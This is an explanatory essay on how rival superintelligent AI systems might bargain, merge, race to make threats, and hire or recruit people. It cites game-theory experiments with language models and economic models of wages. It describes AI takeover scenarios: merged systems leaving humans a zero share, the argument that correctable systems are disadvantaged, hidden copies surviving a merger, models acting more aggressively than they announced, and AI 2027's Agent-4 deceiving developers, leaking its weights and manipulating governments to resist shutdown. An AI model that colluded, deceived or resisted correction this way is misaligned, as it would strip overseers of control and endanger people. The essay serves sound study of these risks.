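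Experiments in predicting a program's behaviour from its source code have had mixed results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models do this much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 human-written strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they had scrambled every name in the code.

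They also had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other, with instructions to be cooperative, deceptive or simply self-interested. The deceptive agents wrote misleading programs but didn't do much better than their opponents. The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first round, and later relied mainly on how the opponent had behaved. All these results come from short scripts in an ordinary programming language. An error rate of 12 per cent would also be far too high for a system whose survival depended on the answer, though a superintelligence would presumably make fewer errors.

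### Merging into one system

In a 2008 message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (*trade or merge?*) suggested that AI systems could merge instead of continually inspecting each other. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements, while companies that merge have to manage people whose interests differ from the company's. Two AI systems could merge without this management problem by building a third system that pursued a weighted average of their goals and transferring all their property to it. Each would need to check the new system only once, during its construction, which Dai thought would be much easier than verifying the code of an existing system. He concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

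The weights need not equal the shares of the dam. If each extra unit of electricity were always worth the same to both goals, a successor maximising the weighted total would give all of it to whichever goal scored higher per unit. Suppose instead that every doubling of electricity is equally valuable. The successor then chooses the theorem-prover's share x to maximise

0.7 × log x + 0.3 × log(1 − x),

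and the best choice is x = 0.7. In this case, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reproduce the division that the two systems might have negotiated.

The town has no part in that formula because it can't win a war. The theorem-prover can refuse to join and fight for 0.6, and the probe-builder can fight for 0.2, so the successor must offer each of them at least that much. The founders lose nothing by leaving the town out, and any weight they gave it would come out of their own shares. So people get a weight of zero, even if neither system bears them any ill will.

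There are two exceptions. First, the townspeople might be able to block or damage the merger, for example by wrecking turbines that supply 2 per cent of the output. The founders might then give them up to that share to avoid the damage, unless they could prevent it with less. Second, one of the founders might already care about people. If one-hundredth of the theorem-prover's concern went to the town, the successor would inherit that concern at a weight of 0.7 × 0.01, and under the same assumptions the town would get 0.7 per cent of the electricity, which might be plenty for a small town. The concern has to exist before the merger, because the bargaining won't create it.

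An ordinary treaty can exclude people in the same way, without the parties having to merge. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present.

Dai took the idea further in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Systems that can merge don't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so Hanson's hope that the same law could also protect people would fail. Dai also argued that human control would put a system at a disadvantage. A system that lets people shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because the partner's future would then depend on what those people decided. If merging makes systems stronger, those that people can still correct may be left out of the most powerful coalition.

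Mergers face the same practical objections as code inspection, and hidden copies are a particular problem. A system could hand over its property to the successor while a copy on a distant server kept the old goals and waited for an opportunity. Dai also saw that some systems might be unable to merge and would have to rewrite their own goals instead, with a trusted third party to confirm that both had done it. When only two blocs remain, there is no third party, so the process could stop at two rivals, where the valley began.

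AI systems may also get better at coordinating gradually, which is a reasonable objection to the picture of many systems suddenly becoming one. Present systems can't merge with one another, and later ones may at first be only somewhat better than people at keeping agreements. Mergers would then reduce the number of independent systems bit by bit, and people might notice the growing concentration of power and limit it before one bloc became overwhelming. But people might also have handed over control of most important things long before perfect mergers became possible, and preventing those mergers would then no longer be up to them. Gradual change is also less reassuring if it takes months instead of decades, or if people can see the blocs forming but can't stop them.

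### Racing to make threats

Binding promises would prevent the preventive war in the valley. Unfortunately, the same ability makes it possible to issue binding threats.

In the original range, any share between 0.6 and 0.8 for the theorem-prover leaves both systems better off than war. The model doesn't determine which of these shares they will agree on. Suppose they would normally meet in the middle, at 0.7. If the theorem-prover first commits itself irrevocably to fight unless it gets 0.79, the probe-builder must choose between 0.21 and a war worth 0.2, so it gives in. The probe-builder could do the same by committing first to a demand for 0.39. If both commit before either knows what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.18 and they go to war.

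The danger of a clash gives the two systems little reason for caution, because each could gain much more by committing than it could lose. If the probe-builder hasn't committed, the theorem-prover gains 0.09 by committing. If the probe-builder has, the theorem-prover gets 0.6 by fighting and 0.61 by giving in, so it loses only 0.01 by committing. Committing without knowing what its rival has done is therefore worthwhile unless the theorem-prover thinks the rival is more than 90 per cent likely to have committed already. The same is true for the probe-builder. Extreme demands leave the other side so little that it loses almost nothing by refusing to back down too.

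Researchers call this a commitment race. It rewards speed over knowledge, so a system might bind itself before it learns how strong its rival is, or even what it wants. A system may also gain by refusing to look at its rival's code, since a threat works best on someone who can see it coming and can't make one in return. It might even change its own goals so that it truly preferred war to any share below 0.79. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI systems that can bind themselves. The remedies it considers worth studying include limiting the power to commit and keeping humans involved. In the valley, though, limiting commitment would also remove the means of avoiding preventive war.

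The systems might do better with a policy of never rewarding threats. The probe-builder could announce that it considers 0.7 fair and will accept a demand for 0.75 only 65 per cent of the time. A theorem-prover that demanded 0.75 would then get 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.6 on average, slightly less than the 0.7 it could have had without a dispute. Small disagreements about fairness would usually end peacefully, and neither system would gain by demanding more. However, the policy has to be in place before the first threat, and the rival has to believe in it. One of the least settled questions in this field is whether very intelligent systems would see the trap early enough to avoid it. The case for optimism is that both systems lose from a clash and can work this out in advance.

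### What present models do

Several recent experiments put language models into conflict with one another. The most warlike behavior appeared in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, publicly announced an intention and then privately chose an action. Both sides moved simultaneously, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

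Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models also hid their intentions, much as Fearon's theory predicts. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than its announcements. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, twice by turning on opponents that had learned to expect restraint.

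In the games where one power was rising and the other declining, the models always reasoned about acting before the balance shifted. This resembles the preventive war in the valley, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A passage of Claude's reasoning shows that the scenario had described the opportunity as one that might not return. The games also always ended with a winner, and the models were playing national leaders in a story about superpowers, which is a common kind of story in their training data. Earlier studies found similar behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one in which models chose among 27 actions during a simulated 14-day crisis, and none de-escalated over its course.

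Models behave very differently when the rules let them enforce agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and each was told to maximise its own points. The study then changed the rules. In some versions, the same players met repeatedly or could see a new partner's record. In others, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign contracts with payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

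The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models became more common.

| Rule added to the game | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
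| New partners, with their own record visible | 32% | not measured |
| New partners, with a longer chain of records visible | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contract | 80% | 100% |

Without added rules, the newer models defected almost every time. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and simulated competition drove it out. With contracts, selfish models reached most of the available gain, and competition increased cooperation. The bargaining model predicts this result if unenforceable promises are the main obstacle.

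The gains were very unequal, though. Under contracts, the version of Gemini without step-by-step reasoning averaged 114 per cent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players had agreed to pay it. GPT-4o averaged 45 per cent. A weaker negotiator can join an agreement that benefits everyone on average and still get little of the benefit. People negotiating with superintelligent systems would be at a much greater disadvantage than GPT-4o was against newer models.

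None of these models could attack its opponent outside the game, hide a copy of itself or rewrite the rules, and nothing they valued was at stake. In the contract games, the experimenters' software also made every payment automatically. Superintelligent rivals would have no experimenter above them, so they could benefit from contracts only after building an enforcer that neither could corrupt.

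## Humans as tools: what AI systems could gain from human work

People who can't fight get no share when rival AI systems divide the dam, but they may still be able to sell their work. The engineers know the turbines, and people in the town can do manual work. Both AI systems could do any of this work better if they had the machines, but economists have a standard reason why the systems might pay people to do it anyway.

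### Why a better worker might hire a worse one

The reason is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade whenever they give up different amounts of one good to make another, even if one of them makes everything faster. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by the AI-risk theorist Yudkowsky (2024), illustrates this with two countries. In Freedonia, 10 hot dogs take 6 hours of work and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and they agree to swap 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

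| | Freedonia's work | Sylvania's work |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 hot dogs, 30 buns: 26 hours | 30 hot dogs, 30 buns: 50 hours |
| With trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns: 25 hours | 45 hot dogs, no buns: 45 hours |

Both end up with the same food for less work by trading two buns for each hot dog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so any exchange rate between those two figures benefits both.

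The law professor Peter Salib, who favours giving AI systems some legal rights, applied the idea to a misaligned AI in a 2025 interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. The AI's main goal is to find prime numbers, which makes it similar to the theorem-prover in the valley. It could use its last computer chip to manage the sweeping of its server racks, or pay a person to sweep and use the chip to find primes. The better it gets at finding primes, the more an hour of chip time is worth to it, and the more it gains by hiring the sweeper.

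### What the example leaves out

The Sylvania example leaves out the cost of keeping workers alive. It takes their hours of work as given and treats labour as the only input to a hot dog. Real workers need food, land and energy to survive, and an employer gains nothing from a worker whose output is worth less than this subsistence cost.

Suppose a Sylvanian makes ten hot dogs a day and needs to eat five. As long as the Sylvanian has a field to grow the ingredients, Sylvania could stop trading and eat its own hot dogs, even if Freedonians worked a thousand times faster. But suppose Freedonia finds a use for the field worth six hot dogs a day. A Sylvanian who rents the field must now pay that much, which leaves four hot dogs, too few to live on. A Sylvanian who owns the field can lease it to Freedonia and live on the rent without working, but may lose both the field and the rent if unable to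 defend it.

So the threat to a less productive party comes from competition for the things it needs to live, and much depends on whether its property rights hold. Yudkowsky gives the example of the European arrival in the Americas, where Ricardo's law didn't make peaceful trade more profitable than conquest, because the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

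By a rough estimate, growing food for a human worker would make sense for an AI system only if that person were worth more to it than one or two of today's most powerful AI chips running day and night. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and crops turn only around 1 per cent of sunlight into plant matter, so feeding one person takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels of 20 per cent efficiency on the same field would yield 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run those chips. This estimate leaves out the cost of the panels and chips.

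Horses are a precedent for workers losing their economic value to machines. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, according to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Carriages and ploughs had made horses more productive, but cars and tractors then replaced them. Horses could still pull as well as before, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed, and many were slaughtered. Unlike horses, people own nearly all of the world's farmland, which could support them even if their work lost its value, as long as someone enforces their ownership.

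Trade can also fail for more mundane reasons. Yudkowsky points out that a billionaire won't pay $77 for a cookie, however much he would enjoy it, if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Filan suggested that a superintelligence might design server racks so delicate that telling humans which parts to sweep, and with which broom, would take more effort than sweeping them itself. Salib accepted both this objection and the point about subsistence, and called for more research on when trade would last.

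### Plenty of plans and too few hands

People would be most useful to an AI system that could design a factory but had no machines to build it with. The system could copy its software in minutes, but making a million robots would take years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that superintelligent systems would at first pay millions of people to build and staff their factories. The systems could hire people who knew nothing about construction, watch them work through the workers' phones and tell them what to do at every step. Kokotajlo calls such a worker a "moist robot". Meanwhile, car factories would switch to making robots, which have components similar to those of cars, and the robots would build more factories.

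In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that AI direction of human workers could raise the world's physical output about tenfold before robots took over. Coaching would double output by bringing ordinary manual workers closer to the best ones, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers who moved to manual jobs after AI took their old ones would double it again. These are rough guesses, from a research note, about what is possible in principle. Davidson and Hadshar think manual wages might rise during this stage, although the influx of office workers could hold them down. Pay might also become more equal, since a dam's engineers would lose much of the advantage of their training if AI could guide anyone through a turbine repair by phone.

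The stage could be short. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that a self-reproducing robot workforce would first double in around a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the workforce. Going from the roughly four million robots in today's factories to a billion takes eight doublings. If the growth rate doubles after every third doubling, those eight take 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 years. Across the full range of one to five, they take between two and six and a half years. Permits, strikes or shortages of materials could lengthen this. The one-year figure is also a forecast, because nobody has built a robot workforce that reproduces itself.

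### When two AI systems bid for the same workers

If the theorem-prover were the only employer in the valley, it could pay the engineers just enough to live on, say 20 units a year. Suppose an engineer's work is worth 100 units to either system. If the probe-builder is hiring too, it can offer 25, the theorem-prover can respond with 30, and the bidding can continue towards 100. It might go even higher, since hiring an engineer also keeps that engineer from working for the other system. A rival also can't take control of human workers through a software flaw, as it might with robots.

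This works only if the engineers are free to change employers. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's workforce, wages rose in much of western Europe, while in much of eastern Europe lords eventually bound peasants to the land. An AI system that could outwit the town's police might find it cheaper to keep its workers under guard than to outbid its rival for them. The two systems could also agree not to compete for staff, just as they might agree to divide the dam's output. If they merged, the town would again have only one employer.

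High wages would also bring the robots sooner. A robot that costs 300 units and replaces one engineer pays for itself in fifteen years if engineers earn 20 a year, but in three if they earn 100. Conflict would be another motive for building robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to race for the military technologies that a robot industry would make possible, and rival AI systems would have the same incentive. If the probe-builder and the theorem-prover started with equal numbers of robots and only the probe-builder doubled its number every year, it would have eight times as many after three years. Neither system could safely let the other get that far ahead, so each would probably put its best human workers on building robots. For a few years, this might be the best-paid work in the valley, though the robots would eventually make all the other jobs unnecessary.

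This argument comes from ordinary economic reasoning, and present markets can't yet test it, because AI systems are still very minor employers.

### Whom AI systems hire today

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do things the agents can't. In a description hosted by the start-up investor Y Combinator, its founder calls the business "turning humans into API's endpoints", meaning services that a program can call on. Mehta and Deshkumar collected the site's public listings on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). They found 303 listings with places for about 12,000 people, while the site reported 539,000 registered workers. The median listing paid $25 per worker and drew 29 applications. About a third of the listings were posted through software channels instead of the ordinary website, though a person may have been behind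 many of those.

Demand from AI agents still looked thin in the spring. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5 per cent required action in the physical world. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. The sites labelled 676 listings as coming from humans and only 72, posted under 20 names, as coming from agents or bots. These labels are unreliable, since in the February data RentAHuman had marked even listings posted by software as human. But two competing sites were nearly empty, and one still had no open listings in August. For now, people offering to work for AI agents far outnumber the jobs, so there is no sign of agents bidding up wages.

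A few people have regular jobs under an AI manager. Andon Labs lets AI agents run small businesses, and when its café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). In the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves. Blooloop quotes the company as saying that Luna hired people "because Luna knew that she needed them". Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so their livelihood doesn't depend on Luna's goals.

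Robots are starting to take over some of this physical work. Van der Hoeven's *Mercedes-Benz Deploys Humanoid Robots in Berlin* describes a test in early 2025 in which Apollo humanoids carried parts to the line and people did the final assembly. In July 2026, an Apollo running Google DeepMind's newest model picked things up from a shelf in 76 per cent of attempts and from the floor in 46 per cent. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but succeeded with a dustpan in only 32 per cent, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google DeepMind says that tasks needing several fingers at once remain difficult.

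General-purpose language models are also learning to control robot bodies. In July 2026, Anthropic found that they couldn't control humanoids without a separate, already trained controller, though newer models were improving quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, now tests how well they control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks after some practice attempts. Human hands are valuable because people have physical skills that AI systems lack, and that gap is already closing before anyone has built a superintelligence.

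A common way to train a robot is for a person to steer it through a task by remote control hundreds of times, as one expert explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A model trained on recordings of those sessions can then do the task alone.

### Wages after machines can do every job

Full automation wouldn't by itself reduce wages to zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which people and computers can both do every kind of work. The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is

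X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Suppose it takes 50 units of computing power to replace a turbine engineer, and each unit could earn 2 somewhere else. An engineer then saves an employer 100. Nobody will pay an engineer more than that, but while computing power is scarce, the engineer still has a job worth having.

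Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment, which doesn't. One might expect people to specialise in a few bottlenecks, as Sylvania specialised in hot dogs. But the number of people is fixed in the model, while computing power keeps growing, so a bottleneck left to people would soon hold everything else back. AI therefore moves into all of them. If all work is bottleneck work, total output approaches

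Y = A(Q + H),

where H is the computing power it would take to replicate the whole human workforce and A is the output from each unit. Human labour earns the fraction H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Taking Restrepo's higher estimate of the computing power of a brain, eight billion people are worth about 10²⁸ operations per second. All the computers in the world now manage about 10²¹, but one estimate of the long-run potential is 10⁵⁴.

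A shrinking share of a growing economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. If they didn't, some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Sylvania has the same escape when it stops trading. Both escapes are vulnerable because they require land and energy that the AI economy also needs. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, and the model assumes that people own the land. It also assumes competitive markets, in which everyone receives the value of what they add. The town can't count on either assumption, since two misaligned superintelligences might ignore its land titles and wage contracts.

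The cost of replacing a worker with AI, which sets a ceiling on wages, could also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. If replacing a worker takes $130,000 a year in computing today, that trend would cut the cost to $10,000 next year and under $800 the year after. Epoch AI measured performance in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the estimate may not apply to physical work such as plumbing.

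Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, brings in the scarce land that Restrepo's main result leaves out. In a standard model of production, the wage is proportional to

A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ,

where A now stands for technology, L for labour including AI workers, and K for physical capital such as factories and roads. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 16 per cent of their old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall only to 63 per cent, and technology 1.6 times as productive would make up the difference. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AI can do every job. But technology can't improve for ever, and land stays scarce. In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, deaths made labour scarcer until wages recovered.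 If AI workers can live on less than people can, nothing stops the fall at the human level. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

Wages might fall suddenly. Anton Korinek, in the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then cause them to collapse. While a few essential jobs still need people, growth everywhere else makes those people scarcer and better paid. Once machines can do the last of these jobs, the premium disappears. Restrepo finds a gentler path for wages if computing power is the limiting factor, because AI then takes over a job only when there is enough computing power to spare. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced agents at once,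 far fewer than the number of workers in the world, although it could support billions of cheaper ones.

None of these economists predicts that people must starve. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even if wages collapsed, because they could live on investment income. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that sells automation, but its reasoning is sound if people keep their investments. In the valley, their income would depend on whether the AI systems kept paying dividends to shareholders who couldn't force them to.

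### Work that people want from people

Some work might keep its value because a human does it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives "the relational sector" as its first candidate for what will stay scarce. A customer may want a barista who remembers their name, or a singer who is physically on stage. Restrepo expects that hospitality and live performance could remain human work, though he doubts that the preference for humans is unlimited. Few parents would insist on a human doctor for a sick child if a vastly better machine were available.

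The demand for such work comes from people, not from the theorem-prover or the probe-builder. The town's barista and singer can't live by selling only to each other, because they need food, water and electricity from an economy that the two systems control. Somebody in the town has to have income from outside it, for example by owning part of the dam. Horses depended on similar demand from the people in charge, who no longer needed them for transport but liked them. Bostrom notes that the number of horses in the United States later recovered to nearly 10 million, mostly because richer Americans enjoyed riding.

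Misaligned AI systems might pay for human work if their goals involved people in some distorted form. A system trained to win human approval could want people to keep approving, which would give it a reason to feed them. But it would use as few resources as it could to get that approval, perhaps by breeding or drugging people so that they were easy to please. A system that valued human-made art might keep artists and have no interest in anyone else. These examples are guesses, since nobody can predict such systems' goals, and they give most people little to rely on. A rival system may be a more dependable source of demand, because competition could make a person's loyalty worth securing long after their labour had lost its value.

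## Humans as pawns: how rival AI systems could recruit and trade people

Strong powers have often paid weaker groups for their loyalty, and colonial history has many examples of what happened to them afterwards. Kokotajlo and the writer Scott Alexander have both compared this history with a future in which people live among rival AI systems.

Their argument starts with a local ruler who is losing a war. The ruler knows that Europeans are dangerous but offers the British a port in return for soldiers, because defeat is the more urgent danger. The ruler's enemy then needs French help to keep up. Both sides lose more land, revenue or control over their own armies with each round of fighting, and neither can send its Europeans home unless the other does too. Eventually the British and the French reach an agreement and no longer need their local allies. Kokotajlo notes that the European powers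 were constantly at war with one another, yet divided much of the world between them fairly peacefully.

This can happen without anyone being foolish, because the two rulers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would keep more independence if neither invited anyone, but a ruler who refuses help while the other accepts it loses the war.

### Tlaxcala and the Ohio Valley

The Spanish conquest of Mexico supports the first part of this argument better than the last. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztec Empire had surrounded and cut off from supplies of salt and cotton. In September 1519 it fought Hernán Cortés, who had only a few hundred soldiers, and then offered him an alliance. The Tlaxcalans sheltered the Spaniards after the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan, the imperial capital, in 1520. They also supplied many of the troops who captured the city the following year, in an army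 where Spaniards were a small minority.

Tlaxcala gained a lot in return. Its old enemy was gone, its nobles went on governing through a town council, and Tlaxcalans who settled the northern frontier in 1591 received the right to carry arms and ride horses. Some of Tlaxcala's privileges lasted until Mexico became independent in 1821. But Tlaxcala lost its independence almost at once. The Spanish crown demanded maize, Spanish ranchers took land, and epidemics killed most of the population within a century. No other European power was competing for Mexico, so Spain had no reason to trade the Tlaxcalans away, and they had no other power to ally with.

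The French and Indian War, which Britain and France fought in North America from 1754 to 1763, fits the end of the argument better. The Delawares, Shawnees and other nations of the Ohio Valley mostly sided with France at first, because French traders threatened their land less than British settlers did. In October 1758 British officials promised to keep settlers out of the country west of the Allegheny Mountains. The Ohio nations stopped fighting, and a month later the French blew up their main fort in the region and left. In 1763 France gave up its claims to almost everything east of the Mississippi, in a treaty that no Native nation had negotiated or signed.

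After the French lost Canada, Britain no longer had to outbid anyone, and its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut the customary gifts of gunpowder and other goods. A coalition associated with the Ottawa leader Pontiac captured eight British forts in 1763, and Britain responded with concessions, including a ban on settlement west of the Appalachians. The boundary moved west again in 1768, ten years after the original promise. In 1783 Britain ceded the whole region to the United States in another treaty with no Native signatories, although several nations had just fought for Britain.

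In both cases the allies had good reasons for their choice and benefited from it. The Ohio nations lost most of their bargaining power when the contest between the empires ended. The Tlaxcalans' privileges lasted much longer, perhaps because Spain still needed loyal settlers and soldiers on its frontier.

### How people could hand over control

In the AI version of the story, states and companies take the place of the local rulers. An air force whose AI system picks targets in a second will defeat one whose officers need a minute, so the slower side has to adopt an AI system too. Banks and ministries face weaker versions of the same pressure. Falling behind harms them immediately, while the harm from a misaligned system is uncertain and may come years later. Alexander suggests that the United States and China might therefore put off dealing with misalignment, much as governments have done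 with global warming.

At this stage the AI systems still need people. Data centres stand on land that people own and use electricity from companies that people manage. Soldiers obey human officers, and judges decide who owns the computer chips. To get any of these, an AI system has to win over the people who control them, and it can offer them cures, weapons or good advice.

In the valley, the theorem-prover has a 70% chance of winning a war and would expect a 70% share of the dam in a settlement. Suppose the town's engineers can still shut down turbines, and their help would shift the odds by 20 percentage points. If they joined the probe-builder, its chance of winning and its likely share would both rise from 30% to 50%. The probe-builder would therefore give up to 20% of the dam's output for their help, and the theorem-prover would give as much to keep them neutral. If the two systems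 bid against each other, the town could end up with nearly a fifth of the electricity.

Now suppose the town lets each system install its own controls on the turbines to prevent blackouts. The engineers can then shift the odds by only 0.01, and neither system will give more than a hundredth of the output for their support. The town would have done better to trade its help earlier, but that is also risky. If the probe-builder promises a permanent fifth of the electricity in return for help today, most of that electricity will be due after the town has nothing left to withhold. As with wages, the two systems could also agree not to bid for the town's help.

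Rival systems might also use people to find out which of them is stronger. In the interview with Salib, Filan wondered whether skirmishes or even games between people and AI systems could show who would win a real war, and so make the war unnecessary. Salib replied that a small fight helps only when the two sides have different estimates of the odds. If two AI systems disagreed about their odds, a limited war between their client states could show which was stronger with little harm to either system, since most of the dead would be human.

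### The *AI 2027* scenario

The most detailed account of how this might happen is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and colleagues (2025) meant it as a serious forecast, though they warn that it is far less well grounded after 2026.

By autumn 2027 OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against its developers. Safety researchers find strong but inconclusive signs of this. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using the system, largely because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

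Agent-5 gets what it wants from the American government by being useful. Senior officials, members of Congress and military leaders talk to it for hours a day and come to depend on its advice. By mid-2028 it controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, and officials almost always approve its recommendations. It then persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The government brings Agent-5 into the armed forces and sets up special economic zones where it plans the factories and the usual regulations don't apply. China's system, DeepCent-2, makes the same argument in Beijing and gets similar zones. Because each government fears the other, both give their AI systems robots and weapons. By this time the two systems have agreed to support each other against humans.

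In 2029 the governments sign a peace treaty that the AI systems have proposed. Under the treaty, a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace both systems. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the goals of its two misaligned predecessors, although its supposed goal is for both countries to flourish. People enjoy about a year of luxury because Consensus-1 is in no hurry. In 2030 it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons to take the land they occupy.

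The other ending of *AI 2027* is less bloody but has a clearer example of people as pawns. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a series of safer systems, the last of which, Safer-4, is loyal to its American overseers. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. It wants a share of the resources in space and doesn't care about China. It would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for a few per cent more of those resources. Chinese leaders hear only about a decoy treaty that appears to give them almost everything they want. Safer-4 reports the real terms to the White House.

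*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, calls the cooperation between Agent-5 and the Chinese system implausible because one is so much stronger and negotiating would be difficult. In Fearon's model, unequal strength changes the terms of a deal but doesn't rule one out. The difficulty of negotiating is a better objection, since the weaker system would have to trust a partner that was improving faster. The critique also objects that the story leaves out the other large American companies.

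In the AI Futures Project's sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, and the president orders Agent-4 shut down. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that without its help their countries will become permanent client states. It also assures them that they can switch it off whenever they like.

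The United States responds by offering 15 per cent of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments refuse, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, and begin using Agent-4. Agent-4 also secretly helps criminal groups, and some governments then turn to it for protection against crime. In the end, Agent-4 and China's system trade their support for a share of outer space. The authoritarian governments that host them discover too late that their AI allies have betrayed them.

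These stories show that the colonial pattern can be described in detail without obvious contradiction. They are weak evidence that it would happen, because the writers chose the events. Kokotajlo finds the sequel's pace a little too fast and its outcome a little too optimistic, but adds that similar events often occur in the project's role-playing exercises. The players in those exercises are people imagining what AI systems would do, so they may share the writers' assumptions.

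### How far AI systems change political views

None of this requires an AI system that can talk anyone into anything. AI 2027 leaves open whether even a superintelligence could do that, and says its plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Experiments with current models have measured a kind of persuasion closer to election campaigning.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 adults in the UK to chat with models meant to change their minds about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the most advanced models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained,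 or roughly four points out of an original ten.

The same experiments suggest that the leading system wouldn't be the only persuasive one. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points because of later training. A small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, when a second model chose the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies. Information about the participant added less than a point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

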